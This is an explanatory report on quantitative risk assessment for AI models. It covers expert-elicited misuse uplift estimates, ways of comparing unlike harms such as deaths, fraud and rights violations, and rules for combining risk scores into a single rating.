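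The average of all the runs would be about 71 deaths a year, roughly seven times the middle result of 10, because the high runs raise the average far more than the low runs reduce it. The developer's figure of 10 deaths is therefore the correct expected toll only if 1 in 100,000 is already an average over the team's uncertainty, rather than its middle guess. A team that doesn't specify which one it means could mislead the board by a factor of seven, even if its arithmetic is correct.

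This simulation still leaves out some uncertainty. Murray and colleagues note that their ranges describe how unsure experts are about an average, not how widely outcomes vary. They expect the method to underestimate risks dominated by rare, extreme events, and recommend modelling those separately. They also assume that the test scores are accurate. If testers failed to bring out what an AI model can do, the estimate at every step that relies on the score would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this error to affect the results more than any other input.

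### Five answers about one step

An earlier pilot shows how much experts can disagree. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about one step in a criminal group's attack on a large company. The step was creating malware (malicious software) and getting it to work on the company's systems. Professional forecasters in a separate study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts considered five of the 40 hacking exercises in the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human teams' times on these five ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

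Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts. Eleven accepted and seven answered every question, but two of those seven had misunderstood the question, so the study excluded their answers. The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each exercise.

The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the AI models available at the time, a gain of 5 to 10 percentage points. For a model that could solve the hardest exercise, the study gives a range of 40–65%. The five final answers behind that range were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%.

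These answers split exactly by discussion group. Members of the first group argued that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard exercises would help them a lot. Those in the second replied that the exercises are isolated puzzles, while real malware work involves many connected problems, and that few people know how to use a model well. The biology trial gives the second view some support, because many participants gained little from capable models. However, novices in a laboratory may be a poor guide to professional criminals.

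The two groups held their discussions separately. A company would have received an estimate of about 72% if it had convened only the first group, or 38% if it had convened only the second. In either case, the experts would have agreed closely, and the company might have mistaken their agreement for reliability. Yet the first group's estimate is 47 points above the baseline and the second's is 13 points above it, so the estimated marginal risk from this step differs by a factor of more than three. The average of all five answers is 58%, which none of the experts gave.

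Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimates with each exercise, because the exercises came in order of difficulty. More time and more experts would probably help with that, but wouldn't necessarily settle the main dispute over what success in an exercise means for a real attack. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more exercises of this kind won't help and that uplift studies would leave experts with less to infer.

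### Nine models of cyber risk

The largest application of the method so far described is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and expressed the harm in dollars. They considered two dozen benchmarks and chose Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which several of the attacks depend on, so the estimates for the steps that involve deception had to be extrapolated from technical skill.

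Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine took part. They estimated only one of the nine scenarios, in which criminals extort money from small businesses by locking their data and threatening to publish it. For that scenario alone, each expert had to produce and then revise 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten inputs at each of five levels of AI ability.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five fictional cybersecurity experts. A human expert checked the resulting uplift estimates for implausible values. Human and simulated experts both estimated the small-business scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower.

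These differences compound, so if one panel's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half of another's, its total is an eighth of the other's. The human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The average of the results simulated from the human experts' estimates was also higher than the middle half of those results, because a minority of very high results pulled it up, as in the calculation for C.

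The comparison can't show which panel was closer to the truth. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and some of their answers were odd. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less uplift from a more capable AI model than from a weaker one, which makes little sense when the stronger model can do everything the weaker one can.

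In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. The leading results then were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The estimates were significantly higher still for an AI model that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. AI increased the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, and no single factor dominated across the scenarios. A developer that measured only the chance of success would have missed much of the increase.

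Murray and colleagues deliberately chose scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so the result of seven in nine doesn't show that AI makes most cyberattacks worse. For eight of the nine scenarios, the estimates came from simulated experts. The figures describe inherent risk, because they assume that attackers had full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Comparisons within one risk model, such as which step gains most from AI, are probably more trustworthy than the totals, because an error in the number of attackers affects every step's contribution equally.

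### Measuring attackers' costs instead

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, ask how far AI reduces the resources needed for an attack. They also begin with representative attacks split into stages. To find out which stages take a lot of resources, they used records of real attacks from the security company Mandiant and asked experts to estimate the relative resources each stage took in past cases. As Murray and colleagues describe the method, a stage counts as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources. The evaluators then measure how far AI reduces the resources needed for the bottlenecks.

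Suppose an attack takes 100 days of work, including one stage that takes 40 days and another that takes 4. An AI model that halves the longer stage saves 20 days, while one that eliminates the shorter stage saves only 4. A benchmark might rank the second model higher because it did a whole task by itself, a mistake that measuring the days saved prevents.

An AI model might also lower the cost of attacks without making any single attack more likely to succeed. If it halved the work, criminals could carry out twice as many attacks with the same staff. This would appear in the basic formula as a rise in attempts. Murray and colleagues include costs in that term in their methodology paper, but prefer probability for the individual steps because it applies to more kinds of risk. Using cost would require converting time, money and knowledge into a common unit. They concede that a purely cost-based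 model may give a simpler measure of uplift.

The cost method seems well suited to A, the fraud risk, since people who commit fraud for money will probably do more of it when it gets cheaper. For C, it doesn't need a baseline probability for an event with almost no history. But to turn 20 days saved into an estimate of deaths, the weapons team would still have to guess how many more people would attempt an attack and how many would succeed.

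### Guesses and false precision

A sceptical director could reasonably object that 1 in 100,000 is a few guesses multiplied together, and that expressing it as a number makes it look like a measurement. Five experts in a two-hour workshop gave estimates for one step that differed by more than a factor of three, and two panels working on the same scenario differed by more than a factor of ten. Touzet and colleagues favour quantification but also warn of "quantitative bias", the tendency to give numbers too much weight even when their accuracy is doubtful.

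One reply is that verbal ratings contain the same guesses and make them harder to see. Suppose the weapons team rated C "very unlikely" instead. To choose that over "unlikely", its members would need some idea of how often people attempt such attacks and how often they succeed, but the board could not question that idea. In the malware study, both groups could have agreed that a very capable AI model would "significantly" help criminals without anyone noticing that one group meant 13 points and the other 47.

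Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in cyber damage. If losses don't rise, somebody needs to review the model, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" could be defended after almost any result. They admit that real data will rarely be this clear, because AI models and patterns of attack are changing at the same time. They prefer to check risk models by predicting the results of uplift studies. That would help with C as well, because a laboratory trial could show that the weapons team was wrong about one of the steps.

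This reply rebuts the suggestion that the team should use words instead, but it doesn't make the numbers more accurate. Numbers can also mislead in a way that words can't. If someone copies C's figure of 10 deaths a year into a table beside B's 20, readers will tend to trust both equally, even though B's is much easier to check.

Touzet and colleagues describe two ways to reduce this danger. One, from Wisakanto and colleagues, is to report broad bands that each span an order of magnitude or more. The other is to show several risk curves, which plot the chance of exceeding each level of harm. The gaps between the curves show how far the experts disagree. With the second method, C's board would see the optimists' and pessimists' results separately. This is better than a blended average when the experts disagree for a reason the board can understand, as they did in the malware study.

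Another option is not to rely on such estimates at all. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which exists to keep submarines watertight, certifies a submarine on evidence from observations, measurements or tests, such as proof that the hull withstands a given pressure. It doesn't accept estimated probabilities, because nobody can verify them. According to Touzet and colleagues, AI developers can't yet offer much evidence of this kind, because they don't understand the inner workings of their models well enough to guarantee how they will behave. Submarine engineers do use probabilities when they lack test evidence, as they did to assess the fire risk from new lithium-ion batteries.

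An AI developer is in a similar position with C, so an estimate is worth having as long as the board knows how wrong it could be. The weapons team could ask the board what it would decide if the chance were 1 in a million a year, and if it were 1 in 10,000. If the decision is the same, the board doesn't need a more precise figure. Otherwise, the team should find out which input contributes most to the uncertainty and spend its testing budget there.

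## Comparing harms that have no common unit

Even if every estimate were exact, the example developer's board would still have to compare $200 million of fraud a year (A) with 20 deaths a year (B) and a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people (C). The model may also cause harms that aren't on this list, such as deepening people's depression without killing them, rejecting job applicants because of their ethnicity, or making the public trust honest sources less. Ziosi and colleagues observe that harms this different may seem incommensurable, meaning no single scale can measure them all.

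The board eventually has to compare harms like fraud and death, because money spent on preventing one isn't available for preventing the other. Risk analysts have four main ways to do this, and each tends to leave something out.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What tends to drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The yearly toll of each harm and a price per unit | Dollars a year | Harms nobody has priced, such as lost trust |
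| Health units | Deaths, ages, illnesses and how long they last | Years of healthy life lost | Financial loss, rights and trust |
| Severity table | The size of each harm and a list of equivalent sizes | A level, such as 1 to 6 | Harms without a row, and differences within a level |
| Multi-criteria analysis | Scores on chosen criteria and a weight for each | A total score | Harms nobody chose as a criterion |

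### Putting a price on each harm

Governments that weigh the benefits of safety measures against their costs usually put a price on deaths, called the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate it from what people will pay, or accept, for small changes in risk. Suppose workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year for an extra $1,000 in annual pay. Among 10,000 such workers, we would expect one extra death a year and $10 million in extra pay, so the value is $10 million. This price applies to small risks spread over many people, not to the certain death of one person.

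At $10 million a death, B costs $200 million a year (20 × $10 million), the same as A. C costs $100 million (10 × $10 million) and ranks last.

A and B tie only because of the price chosen for a death. At the US Department of Transportation's 2023 figure of $13.2 million, B would cost $264 million and rank first. At $5 million, B would cost $100 million and A would rank first. C consists of half as many deaths as B, so it costs half as much at any price and overtakes A only above $20 million a death.

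How much people will pay for safety also depends on their income. Applied strictly, the method would value a poor user's life below a rich user's. Agencies generally avoid this by using one figure for everyone in the country. A developer with users around the world would have to decide whether to use one figure for all of them.

Other harms are harder to price. The developer could add up treatment costs and lost earnings for people whose depression gets worse, but that would leave out the suffering itself. It might measure lost trust by counting the customers who leave, but that would capture the company's loss, not the public's. When nobody can agree on a price, analysts often leave the harm out of the total, which has the same effect as pricing it at zero.

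Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high, partly because it handles unquantifiable harms badly. It still influences practice. They report that Meta's safety framework pairs risk assessments with benefit assessments, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes damage in euros in its example of a quantitative risk estimate.

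### Counting years of healthy life

Health economists compare treatments with the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, a year in poor health counts as less, and being dead counts as 0, so two years at a quality of 0.5 make one QALY. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures loss instead:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years lived with a condition × its weight)

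A disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Researchers get these weights from surveys that ask people to compare health conditions. The Global Burden of Disease study gives moderate depression a weight of about 0.4.

Suppose that the 20 people who die under B would each have lived another 50 years on average, which makes 1,000 DALYs. Suppose also that the model's bad replies leave 1,000 other people with moderate depression for a year, which adds 400. If C's victims are a cross-section of the population with 40 years left on average, C's 10 expected deaths also come to 400 DALYs. B was twice as bad as C when the developer counted deaths, but it is three and a half times as bad in DALYs. The ratio is higher because DALYs include the survivors' depression and because B's victims would have had more years left to live.

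A scores zero apart from any illness the frauds cause. Violated rights and lost trust don't appear at all.

Health units also give some people's deaths more weight than others'. An 80-year-old's death counts for fewer DALYs than a 20-year-old's, and saving the life of someone with a lasting disability gains fewer QALYs than saving someone in full health. US law bars Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, from using cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage, partly because of objections to how QALYs treat disability. For an AI developer, the units are probably most useful within a single risk such as B, where the mental health team has to weigh deaths against much more common injuries.

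### Tables of equivalent severity

A severity table lists amounts of different harms that its designers consider equally bad. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025), which adapts methods from nuclear power and aerospace, gives a detailed example with six levels. The figures below are the minimum for each level.

| Level | Deaths | Damage | Social disruption |
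|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | Large protests that disrupt the economy |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | Riots and violence in several cities |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Widespread rioting, or martial law |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | Severe destabilisation of several states |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | Breakdown of social order in dozens of countries |
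| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Widespread collapse of civilisation |

Wisakanto and colleagues first set the number of deaths at each level, then looked for equivalent amounts of other harms. Their table therefore also puts a price on a death, which is $10 million at four of the six levels. At most levels, one death also corresponds to about 300 people out of work for a year or more.

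The price is only $1 million a death at level 4, which may be a mistake, since one of the examples given for that level is a loss of $500 billion. At level 6 it is $0.8 million, perhaps because $10 million a death would come to far more than the world's total wealth. The table also gives 15,000 lost jobs for level 5, fewer than for level 3, so a developer should check the entries before using the table.

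Societal harms have descriptions instead of numbers, and assessors choose the description closest to the outcome they expect. The rows cover social disruption, geopolitical effects, economic damage and environmental damage. For less tangible effects, such as the erosion of trust, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest structured expert judgement. No row covers psychological injury or violated rights, so an assessor can record a privacy breach as a hazard but will struggle to rate its severity unless it also causes deaths, financial losses or job losses.

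Assessors then rate likelihood over a stated period. Level 8 covers likelihoods from 1 in 10 to certain, and each level below it is ten times less likely, down to level 1 (between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million). Level 0 is for outcomes less likely than 1 in a trillion, so outcomes between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million have no level. Another table converts each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9. The results below assume that the developer rates each year's total as one outcome.

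| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $200 million of fraud | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| B: 20 deaths | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| C: 1 million deaths | 4 | 3 or 4 (on the boundary) | 4 |

C has the highest severity but the lowest risk level because it is so unlikely. The ratings also depend on the developer's choice to rate the total harm for the year. If it rated each event separately, a $1 million fraud would be too small for level 1, so A would drop out of the assessment, and B would fall to risk level 4.

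Broad levels suit C because its estimated probability could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. C's risk level is 4 at any probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. Across the 90% range from the weapons team's simulation (1 in 2.6 million to 1 in 3,900), the level varies only from 3 to 5.

For B, the levels discard information the developer has. B rates a 5 whether it kills 20 people or 699, but drops to 4 if it kills 19. A safeguard that cut deaths from 600 to 30 would leave the rating at 5. The levels also get wider as they rise, from a factor of 20 at level 1 to more than 140 at level 5. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this spacing because they expect AI harms to spread through society and grow.

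Wisakanto and colleagues' method reports the highest risk level it finds, both for each group of the AI system's characteristics and overall, so that milder risks can't dilute a serious one. If one risk had a level of 7 and nine others had a level of 1, the average would be 1.6, which would look reassuring. When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the method uses their highest estimate to avoid underestimating the risk. This caution makes sense for finding dangers, but a board should know that the reported level is not a best guess.

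### Why C moves from last to first

C ranks last when the developer puts a dollar value on each expected death. If the board instead sorts the three risks by their worst outcome, C ranks first, because a million deaths is far worse than one death or a $1 million fraud. Both rankings use the same estimates, so the reversal comes from a value judgement about whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths matters exactly as much as 10 certain deaths.

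Multiplying likelihood by a fixed price per death counts each death the same however many other people die at the same time, and halving the likelihood halves the importance of the risk. Sorting risks by their worst outcome ignores likelihood.

The board could also choose something in between. If it counted each death in C as twice as bad as a death in B, C's cost would rise from $100 million to $200 million and all three risks would tie. Any higher weight would put C first. One reason to add weight is that an attack on this scale could overwhelm hospitals and governments, causing harm well beyond the million deaths. The developer also couldn't learn from the first attack in time to prevent those deaths. On the other hand, each of the 20 people who die under B loses as much as each person who dies under C, and the deaths under B are close to certain.

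Giving C some extra weight seems reasonable if that weight stands for real further damage. Estimating the damage and adding it to C would be even better, because other people could then check the estimate. Sorting by worst outcome alone is much harder to defend, because C would stay first even if its chance fell to 1 in 10 billion.

### Laws and company policies that pair deaths with dollars

Several laws and company policies define a catastrophe by a number of casualties or an amount of money. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's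 Preparedness Framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Definition | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | About $20 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025 | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
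| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million, if 2,000 people match $200 billion |
| Wisakanto and colleagues, severity level 2 | 20 killed | $200 million | $10 million |

The last column is only a rough guide to what the drafters thought a life was worth. Three of the definitions count a serious injury the same as a death. These definitions can be met by casualties or by damage alone, and they don't add the two together. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both of SB 53's thresholds, even though its total cost would be $1.7 billion at the implied rate of $20 million a person.

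These definitions depend on the size of a single event, so they treat the example developer's risks much as a ranking by worst outcome does. C is large enough to count under both SB 53 and OpenAI's framework. A and B never are, because each fraud costs $1 million and each death happens separately. B could kill 200 people in ten years without any incident that met either definition. That is a sensible limit for a law about catastrophes, since other laws deal with fraud and dangerous products. But a developer that used one of these definitions as its only measure of risk would miss all the harm its model does in most years.

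The EU's AI Act instead lists kinds of harm, any one of which makes an incident serious. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* gives four: a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, and so is a breach of rights in which nobody dies or loses money. The definition gives no dollar figure for these harms, so it implies no exchange rate between them. Breaches of rights therefore count without being converted to money, but the definition doesn't help a board decide which of two serious incidents to prevent first.

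### Choosing the weights openly

Multi-criteria analysis requires someone to state the value judgements as numbers. The developer chooses criteria, weights them, and scores each risk from 0 to 100 on each one. Suppose it chooses three criteria and gives the worst risk on each a score of 100, counting only the deaths from C.

| Risk | Expected deaths | Financial loss | Largest single event |
|---|---|---|---|
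| A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 100 |

A single fraud and a single death round to zero on the last criterion because they are so small beside a million deaths. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the totals are 50 for B, 45 for C and 30 for A. With weights of 40%, 20% and 40%, C comes first with 60, then B with 40 and A with 20. C overtakes B whenever the weight on the largest event is more than half the weight on expected deaths, so a director who disagrees with the ranking can see which judgement to challenge.

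The weights still imply a dollar value for a life. In the first set, 20 deaths add 50 points and $200 million adds 30, so one death counts as much as about $17 million. The developer should calculate this figure and ask whether the board would accept it, since people can agree on percentages without noticing this consequence.

A weight also makes sense only for a particular range of harm. If fraud doubled to $400 million and the developer rescaled the scores so that this amount scored 100, A's total wouldn't change despite the extra fraud. To avoid this, the developer can set the weight by asking how much an increase from zero to $200 million of fraud matters, and keep that scale in later years.

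The method can include psychological injury, rights and trust as criteria, so it leaves out less than the other methods do. But someone has to invent a score for each, and there may be no way to check it. Ziosi and colleagues say the suitability of this and similar techniques for frontier AI is largely untested.

### Whether rights can be traded at all

Suppose the developer finds that its model leads employers to reject 500 applicants a year because of their ethnicity, and that each applicant loses $2,000 in earnings. Measured by lost earnings, the harm is $1 million a year, or 0.5% of the cost of A, so hardly anyone reading the total would notice it.

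Harms are hard to compare partly because some are hard to measure. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, contrast threats to human rights, which are difficult to quantify, with threats of physical harm, which can be measured scientifically. Ziosi and colleagues cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung's 2025 work on the AI Act for the similar point that discrimination and other human rights harms are hard to estimate clearly, even in words instead of numbers.

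A deeper objection is that the developer shouldn't offset these harms even if it could measure them perfectly. If an employer rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity, she has been wronged, and other users' savings don't make up for that. Adding her lost earnings to a total implies that enough benefit to others could outweigh the wrong, and so does giving the wrong a weight in a score, however high the weight.

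Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, explains how treating AI harms as risks encourages this. Under risk regulation, regulators usually assume that people will adopt a technology and try to fix its problems, without asking whether it should be used at all. They tend to overlook harms that are hard to quantify and the marginalised people who suffer them, and risk regulation typically isn't designed to compensate the injured. It can also make policy decisions look like technical ones. In the example, an analyst who chose a weight of 5% for discrimination would have made a decision about other people's rights, possibly without the board realising it.

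The usual reply is that every release decision already makes such trades. A developer that releases a model knowing it contributes to some discrimination has in effect decided that the benefits justify the release. Refusing to write down a weight doesn't protect the applicants, and it makes the decision harder to criticise. Even laws meant to protect rights involve balancing. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* describes the AI Act's underlying objective as a proportionate balance between the benefits of AI and the protection of safety, health and fundamental rights. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out that the Act lets providers of high-risk systems leave residual risk that they judge acceptable, and calls this "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

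This reply is right that the board can't avoid a decision, but that doesn't mean every right has a price. European human rights law treats some rights, such as freedom from torture, as absolute. It allows limits on many others only if they are necessary and proportionate, a stricter test than whether total benefits exceed total harms. A developer could similarly refuse to sell the model for hiring until the discrimination stops, whatever the revenue, and still weigh fraud against the cost of preventing it. Releasing a model with a small remaining risk of discrimination doesn't commit the developer to accepting more discrimination for more money.

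### Reporting the harms separately

The board can also ask for a profile that keeps each harm in its own unit. With the figures assumed so far, the example developer's profile would look like this.

| Harm | Estimate for one year |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 from B, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million from C |
| Psychological injury | 1,000 people with moderate depression for a year |
| Financial loss | $200 million from fraud |
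| Violated rights | 500 job applicants rejected because of their ethnicity |
| Public trust | No estimate |

Wisakanto and colleagues include a profile of this kind alongside their overall maximum, because they think a single figure hides how different risks affect society. Their report card groups risks under social fabric, the economic system, critical infrastructure, governance, the environment and public health. Users can substitute their own categories, so a developer could add one for individual rights.

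With a profile, the board can still see the 500 applicants, and the entry "no estimate" shows that nobody has measured the loss of trust, whereas a blank cell might look like a zero. The board can also set a separate limit for each harm, including a limit that no amount of benefit can override.

But a profile doesn't rank anything, and directors looking at five rows may fall back on private weights. Some choices don't need weights. If one safeguard does at least as well as another on every row, does better on at least one, and costs no more, the board should choose it. Otherwise, the profile can reduce the disagreement to a question directors can answer. Suppose one safeguard would prevent 8 of B's deaths a year, another would prevent $120 million of fraud, neither has any other effect, and the developer can afford only one. The board should choose the first if it thinks preventing a death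 is worth more than $15 million.

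## Sums, averages and maximums: combining risk scores

A board can discuss five risks one by one, but a developer that tracks dozens will usually want to reduce them to a few scores, or to one. The rule for combining the individual scores can determine which of two models looks safer, even when everyone agrees on those scores.

Suppose the example developer is choosing between two versions, X and Y, of its next model. Its staff give each version a safety score from 0 to 100 on each risk, where higher is safer.

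| Risk | Version X | Version Y |
|---|---|---|
| A: fraud | 60 | 90 |
| B: deaths after crisis conversations | 60 | 90 |
| C: attack that kills on a mass scale | 60 | 20 |

X is mediocre throughout. Y is much better on A and B but much worse on C.

### How each rule treats a bad score

In these formulas, s₁, s₂ and s₃ are a version's three scores, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their weights, which add up to 1.

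| Rule | Formula | X | Y | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3 | 60 | 66.7 | Y |
| Weighted sum, with half the weight on C | w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ | 60 | 55 | X |
| Weighted geometric mean, with equal weights | s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × s₃^w₃ | 60 | 54.5 | X |
| Worst score | The lowest of s₁, s₂ and s₃ | 60 | 20 | X |
| Veto | Reject if any score is below 30 | Accepted | Rejected | X |

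Good scores can offset a bad one in a mean. Y does 30 points better on both A and B and 40 points worse on C, so its mean is better. A weighted sum also allows this, but the weights determine how much each score counts. Y ranks first whenever C has less than about 43% of the weight, so whoever sets that weight in effect chooses the model.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores, so a score near zero pulls the result down sharply, and a single zero makes the result zero. Good scores can still make up for a bad one above zero, but it is harder. Y ranks first only if C has less than about 27% of the weight.

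The worst-score and veto rules don't allow this trade, but they ignore a lot of information. A version that scored 20 on all three risks would tie with Y on its worst score, although it would be far more dangerous. A veto doesn't rank models, so if the developer set the line at 10 instead of 30, both versions would pass and the board would still have to choose between them.

A less obvious problem with the geometric mean is that its result depends on whether high scores mean safety or danger. Suppose the staff recorded danger instead of safety, by subtracting each score from 100. X would score 40 on everything, and Y would score 10, 10 and 80. Y's geometric mean would be 20, half of X's, so Y would now look much safer. Low numbers pull the geometric mean down sharply, so it reflects a bad result strongly only if bad results get low scores.

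The mean also depends on how the developer divides its list of risks. If the developer split fraud into two kinds and Y scored 90 on both, Y's mean would rise from 66.7 to 72.5 without any change in the model.

Adding is the right rule when the numbers are quantities in the same unit. The current model's expected toll is 20 deaths a year from B and 10 from C, or 30 in total. The maximum would be 20, and it would still be 20 if the model had ten separate risks with an expected toll of 20 each. Expected tolls can be added even when one harm makes another more likely, although such links change the odds of a very bad year. Sums and averages become unreliable when the developer applies them to scores that aren't quantities.

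### What published frameworks do

Schmitz and colleagues (2025) compared how twelve AI risk assessment frameworks combine different kinds of risk. The frameworks came from governments, standards bodies, industry associations and AI institutes. They left out companies' own policies, including the frontier safety frameworks.

It looked at what each framework counts as risk, whether the AI system's application affects how risks combine, how far the framework quantifies individual risks, and how much guidance it gives on combining them.

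Of the twelve frameworks, only NIST's included positive effects in its definition of risk. Frameworks that aimed to minimise risk were about as common as those that encouraged accepting some risk for the sake of benefits. Half of the frameworks explained how to assign numbers to at least some risks, but most of those numbers were labels for verbal ratings. One framework, for example, gives 1 point for "little to no impact" on people's rights and 2 for "moderate" impact. Few used anything an assessor could count, such as the number of people whose rights the system affects.

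Even fewer frameworks explained how to combine the scores, and Schmitz and colleagues found only three numerical rules. The German Data Ethics Commission's Criticality Pyramid and the Alan Turing Institute's human rights framework both take the highest score. VCIO, a German scheme for rating trustworthiness, takes the average. Another framework adds some groups of scores and subtracts others.

None of these rules adjusts its weights to the application. One framework scores the context, but it adds that score to the total without changing the weights of the other risks. The frameworks that do take the application into account give only general guidance on combining risks, so two assessors could follow the same framework and reach different totals.

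Fixed weights are a problem because the same weakness can matter a lot in one product and little in another. A sticker might be enough to tell drivers that a charging station uses AI to estimate charging times, but doctors who use AI to help classify strokes need detailed documentation of its limits. Schmitz and colleagues recommend profiles for particular uses, each with its own weights, alongside common methods for testing the technology.

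That would suit a company that sells one medical tool, but it works less well for the example developer, whose customers use the same model for office work, personal conversations and biology. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose models need standards that don't depend on the application, but nobody has yet agreed on weights for such a standard.

### A worst case that is still an average

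In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) present the Systemic Risk Index, a dashboard that lets users choose the rule for combining risk scores. It covers the four risks that the EU's code of practice prioritises: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The team tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. To make memorised answers less useful, they reworded each item in several ways and placed it in a simulated workplace scenario. They left the original wording out of the final score.

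The dashboard's average setting includes the scores from all altered versions of each item. Its worst-case setting keeps only each item's lowest score, then averages those scores across items. When Emmerson and colleagues switched from average to worst case, every model lost between 14 and 37 points, and two models that were almost level on average ended up far apart.

| Model | Average | Worst case |
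|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |

The method itself causes some of this fall, since the lowest of several scores can't be higher than their average. Random variation in a model's answers will also lower the worst-case score. The rewriting may introduce errors as well. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample of altered items still tested the original harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. If a rewrite accidentally made a request harmless, a model could lose points for answering it, and that low score would count as its worst case. The gap between Llama and Gemma is more informative than the size of either fall, because both models faced the same items.

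Even the worst-case setting averages across items, so good scores can hide bad ones. Suppose a model refused every wording of nine requests but gave a complete answer to one wording of a tenth request. If a refusal scores 100 and a complete answer 0, the model's worst-case score would be 90. For a risk like C, the one answer might matter more than the nine refusals.

The same thing happens one level up. In the published worst-case view, Google's models scored 97.2 on direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, and 24.6 on requests specific enough to be useful in practice. The weapons category score was the average of the two, 60.9, which the dashboard graded B−. Each company's overall score is the plain average of its four category scores.

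Users can also choose how much a model's general ability should count against it. The formula is a weighted geometric mean:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's score on a general capability index, and w is the weight on capability. Suppose a strong model has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50, and a weak one has 60 and 20. When w is 0, only the safety scores count, and the strong model ranks higher, 80 to 60. When w is 0.5, the weak model leads, 69 to 63. The ranking reverses when w is about 0.38.

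Including capability makes sense because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. But a general capability index is a rough measure of that potential damage, and the formula provides no basis for choosing the right weight. The slider is best used to test whether a ranking holds when the weight changes within a reasonable range. If two models switch places at a modest weight, a board shouldn't rely on their order.

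Emmerson and colleagues also asked 21 volunteers about the dashboard. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only ten said they understood what it doesn't represent. The sample was small and the volunteers were rating their own understanding, but directors who receive a single score may well have the same difficulty.

### Letting one high score decide

Some schemes use the maximum instead. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes a way for organisations to classify AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or making payments. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how sensitive its data is, how many people a mistake could affect and whether anyone can undo its actions. An agent is placed in Tier 3, the highest, if it scores 3 on any dimension or is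 fully autonomous, meaning the user can only watch.

One example is a system that advises decision-makers such as doctors. Its average score is only 1.42, but it scores 3 for data sensitivity because it may handle regulated data, so it goes into Tier 3.

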